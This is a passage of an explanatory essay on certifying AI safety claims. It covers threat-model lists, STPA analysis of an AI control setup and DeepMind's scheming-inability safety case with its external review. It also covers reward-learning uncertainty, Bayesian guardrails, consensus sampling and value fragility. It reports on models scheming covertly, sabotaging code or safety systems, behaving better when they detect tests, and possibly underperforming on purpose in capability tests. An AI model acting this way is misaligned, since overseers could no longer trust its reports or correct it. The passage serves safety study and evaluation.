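Google also adds to its list over time. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation and scenarios in which a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, interferes with people's ability to direct it or shut it down. A certifier who had relied on Google's list in August 2025 would have had no entry for manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, says the company is still assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk.

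Older safety-critical industries keep a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what people are doing about each one. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers already produce much of the material for such a log in their test results and safety reports. But they point out that it's unclear which hazards belong in it and who should decide.

### Finding hazards with a diagram

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to look for hazards. Leveson and Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook, and engineers use it in aviation, carmaking and rail. It is designed to catch accidents that happen without any part breaking, because someone gave the wrong instruction or gave the right one too late. An analyst works through four steps:

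1. List the losses that would be unacceptable, such as the theft of secret code, and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw a diagram of every person, team and program that gives instructions, what each one controls, and what feedback each one receives.
3. For each instruction, ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for the wrong length of time.
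4. For each unsafe case, work out how it could come about and what would prevent it.

Mylius applied this to an imaginary AI company that lets an AI agent run experiments on secret code but doesn't know whether the agent is trustworthy. Other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a security team can shut it down. Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety case for the same arrangement earlier in 2025. The table gives Mylius's answers at step 3 for two of the instructions.

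| Instruction | Missing or ineffective | Given wrongly | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team shuts the agent down | Agent keeps running while code leaks | Shutdown when nothing has leaked | Shutdown comes too late | Agent stays off long after the problem is fixed |
| Software resets the agent's memory | Information survives the reset | Reset interrupts a complex task | Reset comes too late | Not applicable |

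A diagram with 24 instructions produces 96 of these boxes. An empty box is easy to see in the table, whereas a workshop leaves no record of the questions nobody thought of.

At step 4, Mylius asked why the security team might shut the agent down too late. One possible reason was that the company wants to finish an important project and the security staff don't have the authority to overrule the head of research. He also found that a software bug could make the memory reset fail and that nothing in the arrangement checks whether it worked. He reports that addressing several factors the analysis made explicit would strengthen the earlier safety case, a sketch that Korbak and colleagues hadn't meant to be exhaustive.

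This is only modest evidence that STPA beats a good workshop, because nobody gave a second group the same scenario and amount of time. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for reliability problems in services. They found defects, and fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the pilot was not about AI.

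STPA also needs a list of hazards to start from. Mylius took 18 from an existing threat model and worked through one of them. The method was therefore good at finding new routes to a harm that others had already identified.

STPA's greatest strength may be in finding failures that have no faulty part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses one such case by requiring safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times. If a company upgrades the model and keeps the old safeguards, they may all still work as designed but no longer be enough.

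### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

A developer can also try to avoid needing a complete list by arguing that the model lacks something that every serious threat requires. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their safety case was about scheming, in which a misaligned model pursues its goals covertly.

The argument involves two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, along with the ability to use that knowledge. Let $H$ mean that the model could cause severe harm by scheming, $S$ that it has stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness. Then:

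1. $H \Rightarrow (S \land A)$: a model that could cause severe harm would need both abilities.
2. $\lnot S \lor \lnot A$: this model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore $\lnot H$: this model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

The logic is valid, so any dispute has to be about the two premises. Google DeepMind expected scheming to do severe harm mainly through sabotage of code, research or decisions, and argued that all three require both abilities. Part of its reasoning was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

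For the second premise, Google used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. It has kept using them, and reports that the later Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

If the first premise is true, this approach also rules out routes to severe harm that nobody has thought of. If the premise is false, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

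### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by people outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise not involved.

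The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked each step of the argument, built their own model of the system, listed their own routes to severe harm and weighed the test evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of a developer writing its own safety case.

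They worked out four routes to severe harm in detail:

| Route | Situational awareness needed? | Stealth needed? | Reviewers' view of its plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model takes advantage | Probably | Generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems | No | No | High without strong oversight |
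| A misaligned model causes the harm directly | Yes, but less than Google DeepMind assumed | Yes, but less than Google DeepMind assumed | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee gives the model too much access by mistake | Helpful but not necessary | Helpful but not necessary | Moderate without extra safeguards |

The last column records the reviewers' judgement, and they had no data on how often such things happen. But the claims about what each route requires directly challenge the first premise. If an employee's mistake is enough, the model could cause severe harm even if Google DeepMind's tests of its abilities were completely accurate.

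### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Google DeepMind's first premise relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases where humans had done so. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, an error in a software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a bad change that got past the normal controls without any skill at concealment.

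CrowdStrike is a much better counter-example than Knight Capital. Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which falls short of that definition, while the reviewers put losses in the CrowdStrike case at about $2 billion in the UK alone.

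Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its safety case is about deliberate and hidden sabotage. An accident shows that oversight sometimes misses a disastrous change, but not that a saboteur could count on this. But the claim was that humans "cannot" cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, and one counter-example is enough to refute it. If Google DeepMind claimed instead that oversight usually prevents severe harm, it could conclude only that the model would usually fail to cause it.

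The second premise was also weaker than it looked. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern, so the reviewers count them as closer to three separate tests. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

They also recommended that Google DeepMind show that both abilities are missing, not just one. This would help if one ability alone is enough to cause harm, but it would not address over-reliance or mistaken access, which require neither ability.

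### Four undefined terms

Barrett and colleagues couldn't work out exactly what the safety case covered, because it left four important terms undefined or vague.

Google DeepMind gave no threshold for **severe harm**, and in other work it said that society should decide which harms are severe. That's a respectable view, but testers still need to know which harms to test for.

"The AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the language model together with its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers drew a diagram of a realistic internal deployment with eleven components, but the tests examined only one of them, the language model.

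**Internal deployment** could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Mistakes could do far more damage if the deployment is Google-wide.

**Period of validity.** The safety case was meant to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but had no measurable test for when it would expire. Google was working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked, because better planning and situational understanding make a better product. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a later model, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in its misalignment tests but judged the later model too inconsistent to reach the warning level.

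Each of these gaps makes it impossible to count the variants. A certifier can't tell whether the list includes a version with tools and memory, or one released in the fifth month.

The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. It did not mention scheming, though the text was mostly about scheming. An employee's mistake is outside the claim's scope if the claim is read as being only about scheming, but it is a threat that Google DeepMind left out if the claim is read broadly.

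### What can be said for Google DeepMind

The reviewers thought well of much of the paper. It had a clear main claim and avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are good. Google DeepMind laid out the structure of its argument, listed some of the argument's defeaters and released its tests for others to use. Few developers give outsiders this much to criticise, and the reviewers said the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

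It's also unclear whether Google ever used the safety case to decide on a release. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and illustrative, and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers held the safety case to the standards for a release decision, which is harsh if it was a research paper. But Google cited it in the model's official documentation, so readers had some reason to take it as more than research.

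That defence has since weakened. In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google introduced a formal "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it now needs an assessment of the remaining risk, while a model that reaches none of Google's levels counts as acceptable. The theory about which abilities matter therefore partly determines which models get closer scrutiny.

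Phuong and colleagues also had a good reason to test abilities instead of tendencies. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more adversarial auditor. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test and usually behaved better when they did, so these rates may underestimate misbehaviour in real use. Phuong and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming the worst about the model's goals. However, a model could also underperform on purpose in a test of ability. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, as the reviewers point out, never ruled it out.

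### When the list rests on a theory

If Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth, the safety claim holds for code sabotage, research sabotage and decision sabotage. But all three results depend on the same theory about what severe harm requires, and experts dispute that theory. The claim is therefore no more secure than the theory, even if it holds for every threat model on the list.

More testing can't make up for doubt about the theory. Let $p$ be a certifier's confidence in the theory, and $r$ her confidence that the test results are right if the theory is. Then the argument supports the claim with confidence $p \times r$, which can't exceed $p$. If she is 80% confident in the theory, even perfect tests support the claim with only 80% confidence. The model may be safe for some other reason, but she would need a separate argument for that.

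She can show the problem by working out the answer twice, as Qin and Tong do with disputed readings. The Gemini claim is settled for the listed threats if she assumes the theory, but otherwise she has to add the reviewers' four routes and look for evidence on each. Tests of stealth and awareness provide little evidence on two of them. If she still wants to leave a route out, she needs grounds for calling it negligible.

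### Why nobody can prove that a list is complete

A list of threat models can cover every possible case and still be too general to test. For example, "somebody intends the harm" and "nobody intends the harm" together cover everything, but a tester can't do anything with the second entry until someone describes how such a harm might happen, and the list of those descriptions may be incomplete.

STPA has this problem as well. An analyst can check that every box in the table has an answer, but the table covers only the instructions in the diagram. Mylius left the design and testing of the safeguards out of his diagram and treated the internet as outside the system. Those choices were reasonable for a demonstration, but the table has no box for a threat that begins somewhere the diagram omits. The analyst could draw a larger diagram, but it would also leave things out.

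A list can also go out of date. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that new routes to harm appear, people discover new jailbreaks, and the steps of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier. A list that was complete when a certifier signed it might be incomplete a year later, even if nobody had changed the model.

### Evidence that a list is nearly complete

A certifier can still gather evidence that few threats are missing. The most useful check is to have a second team make its own list without seeing the first. If the second team finds almost nothing new, few threats probably remain unlisted.

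Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds $n_1$ threats, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the first team finds 20 threats and the second finds 18, with 15 in common. The second team found 75% of the first team's threats. If it also found 75% of all threats, there are 18 / 0.75 = 24 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about one is missing. If they had only 6 in common, the estimate would be 60 threats, of which the teams would have found 32 and missed 28.

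Estimating the number of missing threats from the overlap between teams' lists usually gives too low a number. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find, but experts read the same papers and think of the same well-known scenarios. Two teams from the same background could list the same 20 threats and miss the same ten. The estimate also depends on how finely the teams divide threats, and it doesn't show whether the missing ones are trivial or catastrophic. A low estimate is therefore weak reassurance, though a high one is still a useful warning.

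The Google DeepMind review is a partial version of this check. Two of the reviewers' four routes, over-reliance and mistaken access, have no counterpart among the company's three forms of sabotage. This is strong evidence that the list was far from complete for the broad claim. But the reviewers had read the safety case first and were looking for gaps in it, so they were more likely to find something new than a team that hadn't seen it. The reviewers recommend that future reviewers make their own list before looking at the developer's.

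The six reviewers' experience also suggests that a second team needs several kinds of expert. On first reading, they together noticed many of the problems they later developed, and those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. When they reread their first notes at the end, they found several significant points they had never followed up, including the possibility that a model can scheme a little rather than fully or not at all. Structured questioning of experts can help to collect such doubts.

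A certifier can also check the list against recent accidents and near misses that weren't used to write it, and count how many fit an existing entry. If several don't, the list is missing whole categories. This works less well for rare disasters, since there may be no incidents to compare.

The invented company would do badly on this kind of check. Its list has no entry for an honest employee who gives the model too much access, a threat the Gemini reviewers considered moderately plausible. Adding that threat model for all four versions, in both the middle and the strongest set-ups, would raise the number of variants from 32 to 40. The company has no results for the eight new variants, so the certifier can't yet say whether the claim is true in them.

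More threats will turn up after the certificate is issued, so the company also needs a way to notice them. AISI suggests that developers keep testing a model while it is on sale, or pay outsiders who report new jailbreaks, and then improve the safeguards or restrict access if the risk becomes unacceptable. Both methods work best for threats that resemble known ones, so a bounty for jailbreaks would not have brought in a report about an employee's misplaced trust.

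## When the definition of safe behaviour is itself disputed

The invented company's count of 40 variants holds only if everyone agrees on what counts as completing the dangerous task. Suppose the company counts only complete runs, while its critics also count runs in which the model does the hardest step and leaves the easy ones to the user. Each definition is a separate reward specification, so the list doubles to 80 variants.

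This dispute is fairly easy to handle. If the company kept its transcripts, graders can score the same runs under both definitions. Every complete run counted under the narrow definition also counts under the critics' broad one, so if the rate is below 1% on the broad definition, it must be below 1% on the narrow one too. The certifier can therefore check the broad definition and ignore the narrow one if the claim holds.

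Many disputes aren't nested like this. One reviewer may worry that a model will reveal a patient's records, and another that it will withhold them from her doctor in an emergency. A model can do well on either definition and badly on the other. AI researchers have the same problem in training, when they try to work out from limited data what people want, and some of their methods are useful to a certifier.

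### Why data leave several definitions standing

A reward function assigns each possible behaviour a number for how good it is. Developers often learn this function from data, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or people's choices between two responses. Suppose a reviewer prefers a polite refusal to a rude answer that contains dangerous instructions. She may object to the instructions, the rudeness or both, and her choice doesn't show which. This problem is called partial identifiability, meaning that the data rule out some reward functions but are consistent with more than one.

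Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that remain the feasible set. Each piece of feedback $f_i$ is consistent with some set of reward functions, $\mathcal{R}_{f_i}$, and the feasible set is what these sets have in common:

$$\mathcal{R}_F = \bigcap_i \mathcal{R}_{f_i}.$$

More feedback can only shrink the feasible set, whereas more readings could only enlarge Qin and Tong's identified set. The true reward function stays in the feasible set as long as all the feedback is correct, but the set may exclude it if a reviewer clicks on the wrong response and the developer treats her choice as a strict constraint.

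Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer $x$ whose error $L(r, x)$ is smallest in the worst case:

$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_F} L(r, x).$$

If the answer is a single number that could lie anywhere between $m$ and $M$, the best choice is the midpoint, and the worst possible error is $(M - m)/2$.

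They illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true value is 0.39. The learner gets one demonstration, two comparisons of driving policies and three comparisons of single trips, all consistent with Alice's real preferences.

These six pieces of feedback allow any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary answer from the range could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the feedback doesn't establish which driver Alice prefers. A developer who reported only the midpoint would hide this uncertainty, so a certifier should ask for the whole range.

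### What worst-case caution costs

Estimating a preference is easier than acting on one. A robust Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the decision maker knows only a set of possibilities, one of them true, for the rewards or for how the world responds to actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, A and B, and two candidate reward functions. The first gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second swaps these values.

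Let $x$ be the probability of choosing A at each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later payoffs, so that earning 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. The policy's expected return under the less favourable reward function is

$$\frac{\min\{x, 1-x\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is largest when $x = 1/2$. Someone who always chooses A may earn nothing, while someone who tosses a coin earns half the maximum on average, whichever reward function is true.

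With $\gamma = 0.9$, a decision maker who knew the true reward function would earn 10, while the coin-tosser earns 5, so her caution loses half of the achievable return. But if she can see her rewards, she can choose at random once, then keep that action if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. This raises her expected return to $1/2 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9.5. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from never learning which reward function is true.

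Learning helps this much only because there are only two candidate definitions. Suppose we add every compromise between them, including one that gives either action a reward of 0.5. Under that compromise, nobody can get a total reward above 5, however much they observe, so the best guarantee falls back to 5. A certifier who adds compromise definitions to be fair to everyone should check that somebody holds them, because they can determine the worst case.

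Choosing at random is also an odd way to make a model safe. In the dispute over patient records, a model that reveals them half the time does what one reviewer fears in half of all cases and what the other fears in the rest. Both would probably refuse to certify it, because each has set a low limit on harm that a good average doesn't satisfy. The worst-case method can find something better only if the model has another option that is acceptable under both definitions, such as passing the request to a human.

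When the list of candidate reward functions is finite, a standard linear program can find the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. Defending the choice of list is harder. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach, which includes every objective within a certain distance of an estimated one. The user picks both the distance measure and the radius, so an objective just outside the boundary is excluded by the user's choice, even if there is no evidence against it.

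### Cutting the list down with evidence

It would be better to drop a candidate because it predicted badly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for a guardrail that checks each action before an AI takes it. In this framework, a theory describes how the observed data arise and how likely harm is after each action. It can also include an interpretation of "harm".

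Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is true. If the committee averages its predictions, the other members may outweigh the one who is right. Listening only to the most pessimistic member avoids this, but it lets one member with an implausible theory veto every action. The researchers instead listen to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible given the evidence.

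Plausibility here means the theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior (its probability before the data) multiplied by how well it predicted the data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it:

$$I^\alpha = \Big\{\, i_n : P(i_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D) \,\Big\}.$$

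Here $i_n$ is the theory in $n$th place and $D$ is the data. The table shows an invented case with four theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Fraction of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 0.08 | 6% |
| D | 2% | 0.02 | 40% |

With a cut-off of 0.1, only A and B remain, and the highest predicted chance of harm is 0.2%. A cut-off of 0.05 also keeps C and gives 6%, while a cut-off of 0.01 keeps all four and gives 40%. The weighted average of all four predictions is 1.4%, so with a high cut-off, this method can be less cautious than averaging, even though it is meant to be cautious.

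The cut-off therefore has to be low enough to keep the true theory. Let $P(i^*)$ be the true theory's prior and $\delta$ the chance of error that the user will tolerate. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha < \delta \, P(i^*),$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory stays in the set at all times, however much data arrives. While it is in the set, the real chance of harm can't exceed the worst prediction there:

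$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

The proof relies on the true theory generating the data, so the data rarely push its probability far below its prior. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If that never happens, its probability stays above $\alpha$, and because the running total can't exceed 1, the true theory always passes the test.

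If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the tolerated error is 0.05, the cut-off must be below 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The guardrail may then have to keep theories with a probability of about one in 2,000. All four theories in the table would be well above the cut-off, so the guardrail would have to work with a 40% chance of harm. With a longer list of 1,000 equally likely theories, each has a prior of 0.001 and the cut-off falls further, to below 0.00005.

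The certifier doesn't know which theory is true, so she can't look up its prior. Instead, she has to choose the least likely theory she is unwilling to exclude and use that theory's prior to set the cut-off. People who disagree about the definition of harm may well disagree about these priors too, but they can see how the cut-off depends on them.

### Caution in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent earns a reward for each pull, but the machine explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, each lasting at most 25 pulls.

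The guardrail rejected almost every action when the cut-off was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When the cut-off was near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At cut-offs in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse. With high cut-offs, it also usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

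This is a toy problem, and it gives no strong reason to prefer the new guardrail to an average in practice. The new guardrail's advantage is its guarantee, but that guarantee requires the low cut-offs that made the agent nearly useless. Guarding each action separately can also still leave a high total risk over an episode. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, about 93% of full episodes would end in one.

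### When evidence can't decide

Evidence can't distinguish between theories that make the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with a theory about when someone records harm. As long as the recording system works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the system fails and misses some harm, the data will favour the theory about records. A low enough cut-off at least keeps both theories in the set until the first failure, so the guardrail can treat tampering with the records as a possible harm.

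More testing often cannot settle disputes about values. For example, more hijacking tests could show how often an attacker gets an agent to send a stranger an innocuous email, but not whether that counts as harm. A survey might provide evidence if the parties agreed to define harm as what users object to. Without such an agreement, the certifier has to report the result under both definitions.

The problem is more serious if the true theory was never on the list. Its prior is then zero, so no cut-off satisfies the condition, and the bound on harm no longer applies, however much data is collected. In the simplest setting, where observations are independent and come from the same source, the probability moves to the listed theories that come closest to predicting the data. But a theory can predict ordinary data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about rare harms. A certifier should expect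 lists of definitions to have gaps, just as lists of threats do.

### Requiring agreement between models

Consensus sampling avoids listing definitions at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models and assume that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. For a given prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it generate an output.
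2. Ask all $k$ models how likely they were to produce that output.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the average of all $k$, and accept the output with that probability.
4. If it fails, try again, up to $R$ times in all. If nothing passes, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. An output passes about 86% of the time if the models assign it probabilities of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003. It passes less than 1% of the time if the probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.5, because only one model is likely to produce it.

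Let $U$ be the set of outputs that someone considers unsafe, $q(U)$ the chance that the method produces one of them, and $p_{(i)}(U)$ the $i$th lowest chance among the $k$ models. Then, for every possible $U$,

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U).$$

In each round, the probability of producing a given output is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't be more than the average for any particular group of $s$ models, including the safest $s$. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the total risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models.

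The company and its critics don't have to agree on $U$, because the bound holds under both of their definitions at once, even if different models are safest under each. But the bound is only relative to the models themselves. If 10% of the safest models' outputs are unsafe by a strict critic's definition, then with $R = 10$ the bound is 100%, which gives no protection.

The method also needs models that often agree. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between safe models by adding up, for every output, the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no outputs in common have an overlap of 0. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This bound is 35% after ten rounds and takes 44 rounds to fall to 1%. The risk could then be up to 44 times the safe models'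 average risk. That is acceptable if the average is one in a million, but if it is 0.1%, the bound on risk is 4.4%, which is too high to support the invented company's 1% claim.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in its images. The method never returned an unsafe image, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%. The unsafe source was also easy to catch, because it assigned its own images a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, which seems right.

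The method is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers than for long text, which is much harder because two harmless language models may have almost no chance of writing the same page. It also can't deal with harms that depend on many outputs together, such as treating one group of people worse than another, and the risk adds up with repeated use.

### How much misspecification a filter can tolerate

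All these methods allow some error in the definition of safe behaviour. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how much error would cause a disaster. In their model, researchers compare an agent's values with human values and release the agent if the two disagree on at most a share $\beta$ of all possible states of the world. The agent then pursues its own values with ever greater power. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if this pursuit pushes the outcome to the worst state by human standards.

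In their example, an agent controls two railway switches.

| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but it will still crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass whenever the filter allows it to be wrong about even one state. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so a filter that allows the agent to be wrong about one state in a million still isn't strict enough.

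The result is less bleak if humans consider many states perfect, because the agent must be wrong about all of those and at least one more. If 99 out of 1,000 states are perfect, no catastrophic agent can pass a filter that allows 9% disagreement. This assumes that human values distinguish at least three levels. But in a continuous world, where states can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, a catastrophic agent can pass any filter that allows some disagreement. Its values can match human values everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst state.

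Giving the agent the right list of things to care about doesn't solve the problem either. A restaurant agent may care about meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weight them wrongly. It could then sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

These theorems show that catastrophic agents can pass. They don't show that training is likely to produce one, and Cross and colleagues say the spiked values in their proof aren't particularly natural. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which values training tends to produce. But a certifier can't use low disagreement on random tests as proof of safety if the agent will search hard for the few cases where the test was wrong.

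Worst-case policies can handle this, but only by searching less hard. Suppose the railway's designers know that one of the agent's four values may be much too high, but not which one. No fixed setting then guarantees anything. By my reckoning from the table, choosing at random among three settings gives the best guarantee, but the trains still crash about 28% of the time.

The mixture works better with more states. If the agent is wrong about 1% of states and picks at random from the 10% it rates highest, each choice has at most a 10% chance of being a mistake, which is still far too high if each mistake is a train crash. Agents that choose this way are called quantilizers, and Cross and colleagues suggest them as an alternative to agents that always pick the best-rated option.

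**The Bayesian cut-off** works with any number of catastrophic theories, provided that the true theory has a high enough prior. If nobody has observed a crash, the data can't distinguish a theory that classes crashes as acceptable from one that classes them as harmful. The guardrail keeps both theories and blocks the crash because it acts on the pessimistic one. But for every other untested state, there may be an equally well-fitting theory that classes it as disastrous, and the guardrail would then block those states too. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

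**Consensus sampling** tolerates models that are wrong in different ways. If one of three railway agents proposes a plan that would cause a crash and the other two would almost never propose it, the method will rarely output that plan. However, agents that optimise hard put nearly all their probability on a single plan. Two good agents with slightly different plans would then have almost no overlap, and the method would nearly always abstain. It also gives no protection against an error that all the models share. Companies that train on similar data, with similar instructions about what counts as harm, could easily produce models with the same error, and agreement between those models would be poor evidence that the definition of safe behaviour was right.

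## All variants, most variants, or all but named exceptions

The certifier needs a rule for turning the results for each variant into one verdict. The invented company's claim was true in 57 of its original 60 variants. It fails under the unanimity rule, which requires a claim to be true in every variant. It just passes under a share rule with a 95% threshold, since 57 out of 60 is exactly 95%. Under the named-exception rule, it passes if the certifier listed all three failing variants as exceptions beforehand, and fails otherwise.

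### Supervaluationism

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem with vague and ambiguous language. In the 19th century, New York's inspector of fish oil demanded $75 from a fisherman for inspecting three casks of whale oil. In everyday speech a whale was a fish, so whale oil was fish oil, but the fisherman replied that whales are mammals.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975, evaluates a vague sentence under every admissible way of making it precise. The sentence is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. "Whale oil is fish oil" is neither, because its truth depends on whether "fish" includes whales, but "Whale oil either is or isn't fish oil" is true because it holds whichever meaning we use.

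This is the unanimity rule applied to meanings instead of variants, and "neither" corresponds to an identified set of {yes, no}. The comparison works best when the variants are rival accounts of the same thing, such as two definitions of harm. Model versions all exist at once, so if a company says that all four of its versions stay under 1% and one doesn't, the claim is false rather than "neither". The unanimity rule blocks the certificate in both cases.

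### Five conditions that only unanimity meets

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, ask which rules for combining such verdicts are reasonable. They use the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a group, such as a panel of judges, can combine its members' opinions. Applied to variants, their five conditions are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for any pattern of true and false across the variants.
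2. **Consequence-closed truth.** If the claims that pass together imply another claim, that claim passes too.
3. **Global unanimity preservation.** If all the variants agree about every claim, the rule adopts their answers.
4. **Sentence-wise independence.** Whether a claim passes depends only on which variants it is true in, and results for other claims make no difference.
5. **Sensitivity.** Each variant can make a difference to some result in at least one situation.

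They prove that unanimity is the only rule that meets all five. The theorem assumes that a certifier who can consider any two claims can also consider "both are true" and the negation of each.

Unanimity leaves many claims undecided, which is a problem for anyone who needs an answer to every question. List and colleagues show that no rule can meet the five conditions and also give every claim a definite yes or no. If we drop sensitivity to get definite answers, the result for a single variant has to determine every answer. The New York court in the whale oil case had to rule for somebody, so it chose the everyday meaning of "fish" and found for the inspector. A certifier is in a better position because she can decline to certify.

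Some philosophers prefer the opposite rule, subvaluationism, under which a sentence is true if at least one reading makes it true. This rule is no use for safety claims, because the invented company could certify its claim by citing a single variant and its critics could certify the opposite by citing another.

### Why the proof works

In the proof, a set of variants is sufficient for a claim if the claim passes when it is true in exactly those variants and false in the rest. The fourth condition implies that the sufficient sets fully determine the rule, and the second implies that they are the same for every claim.

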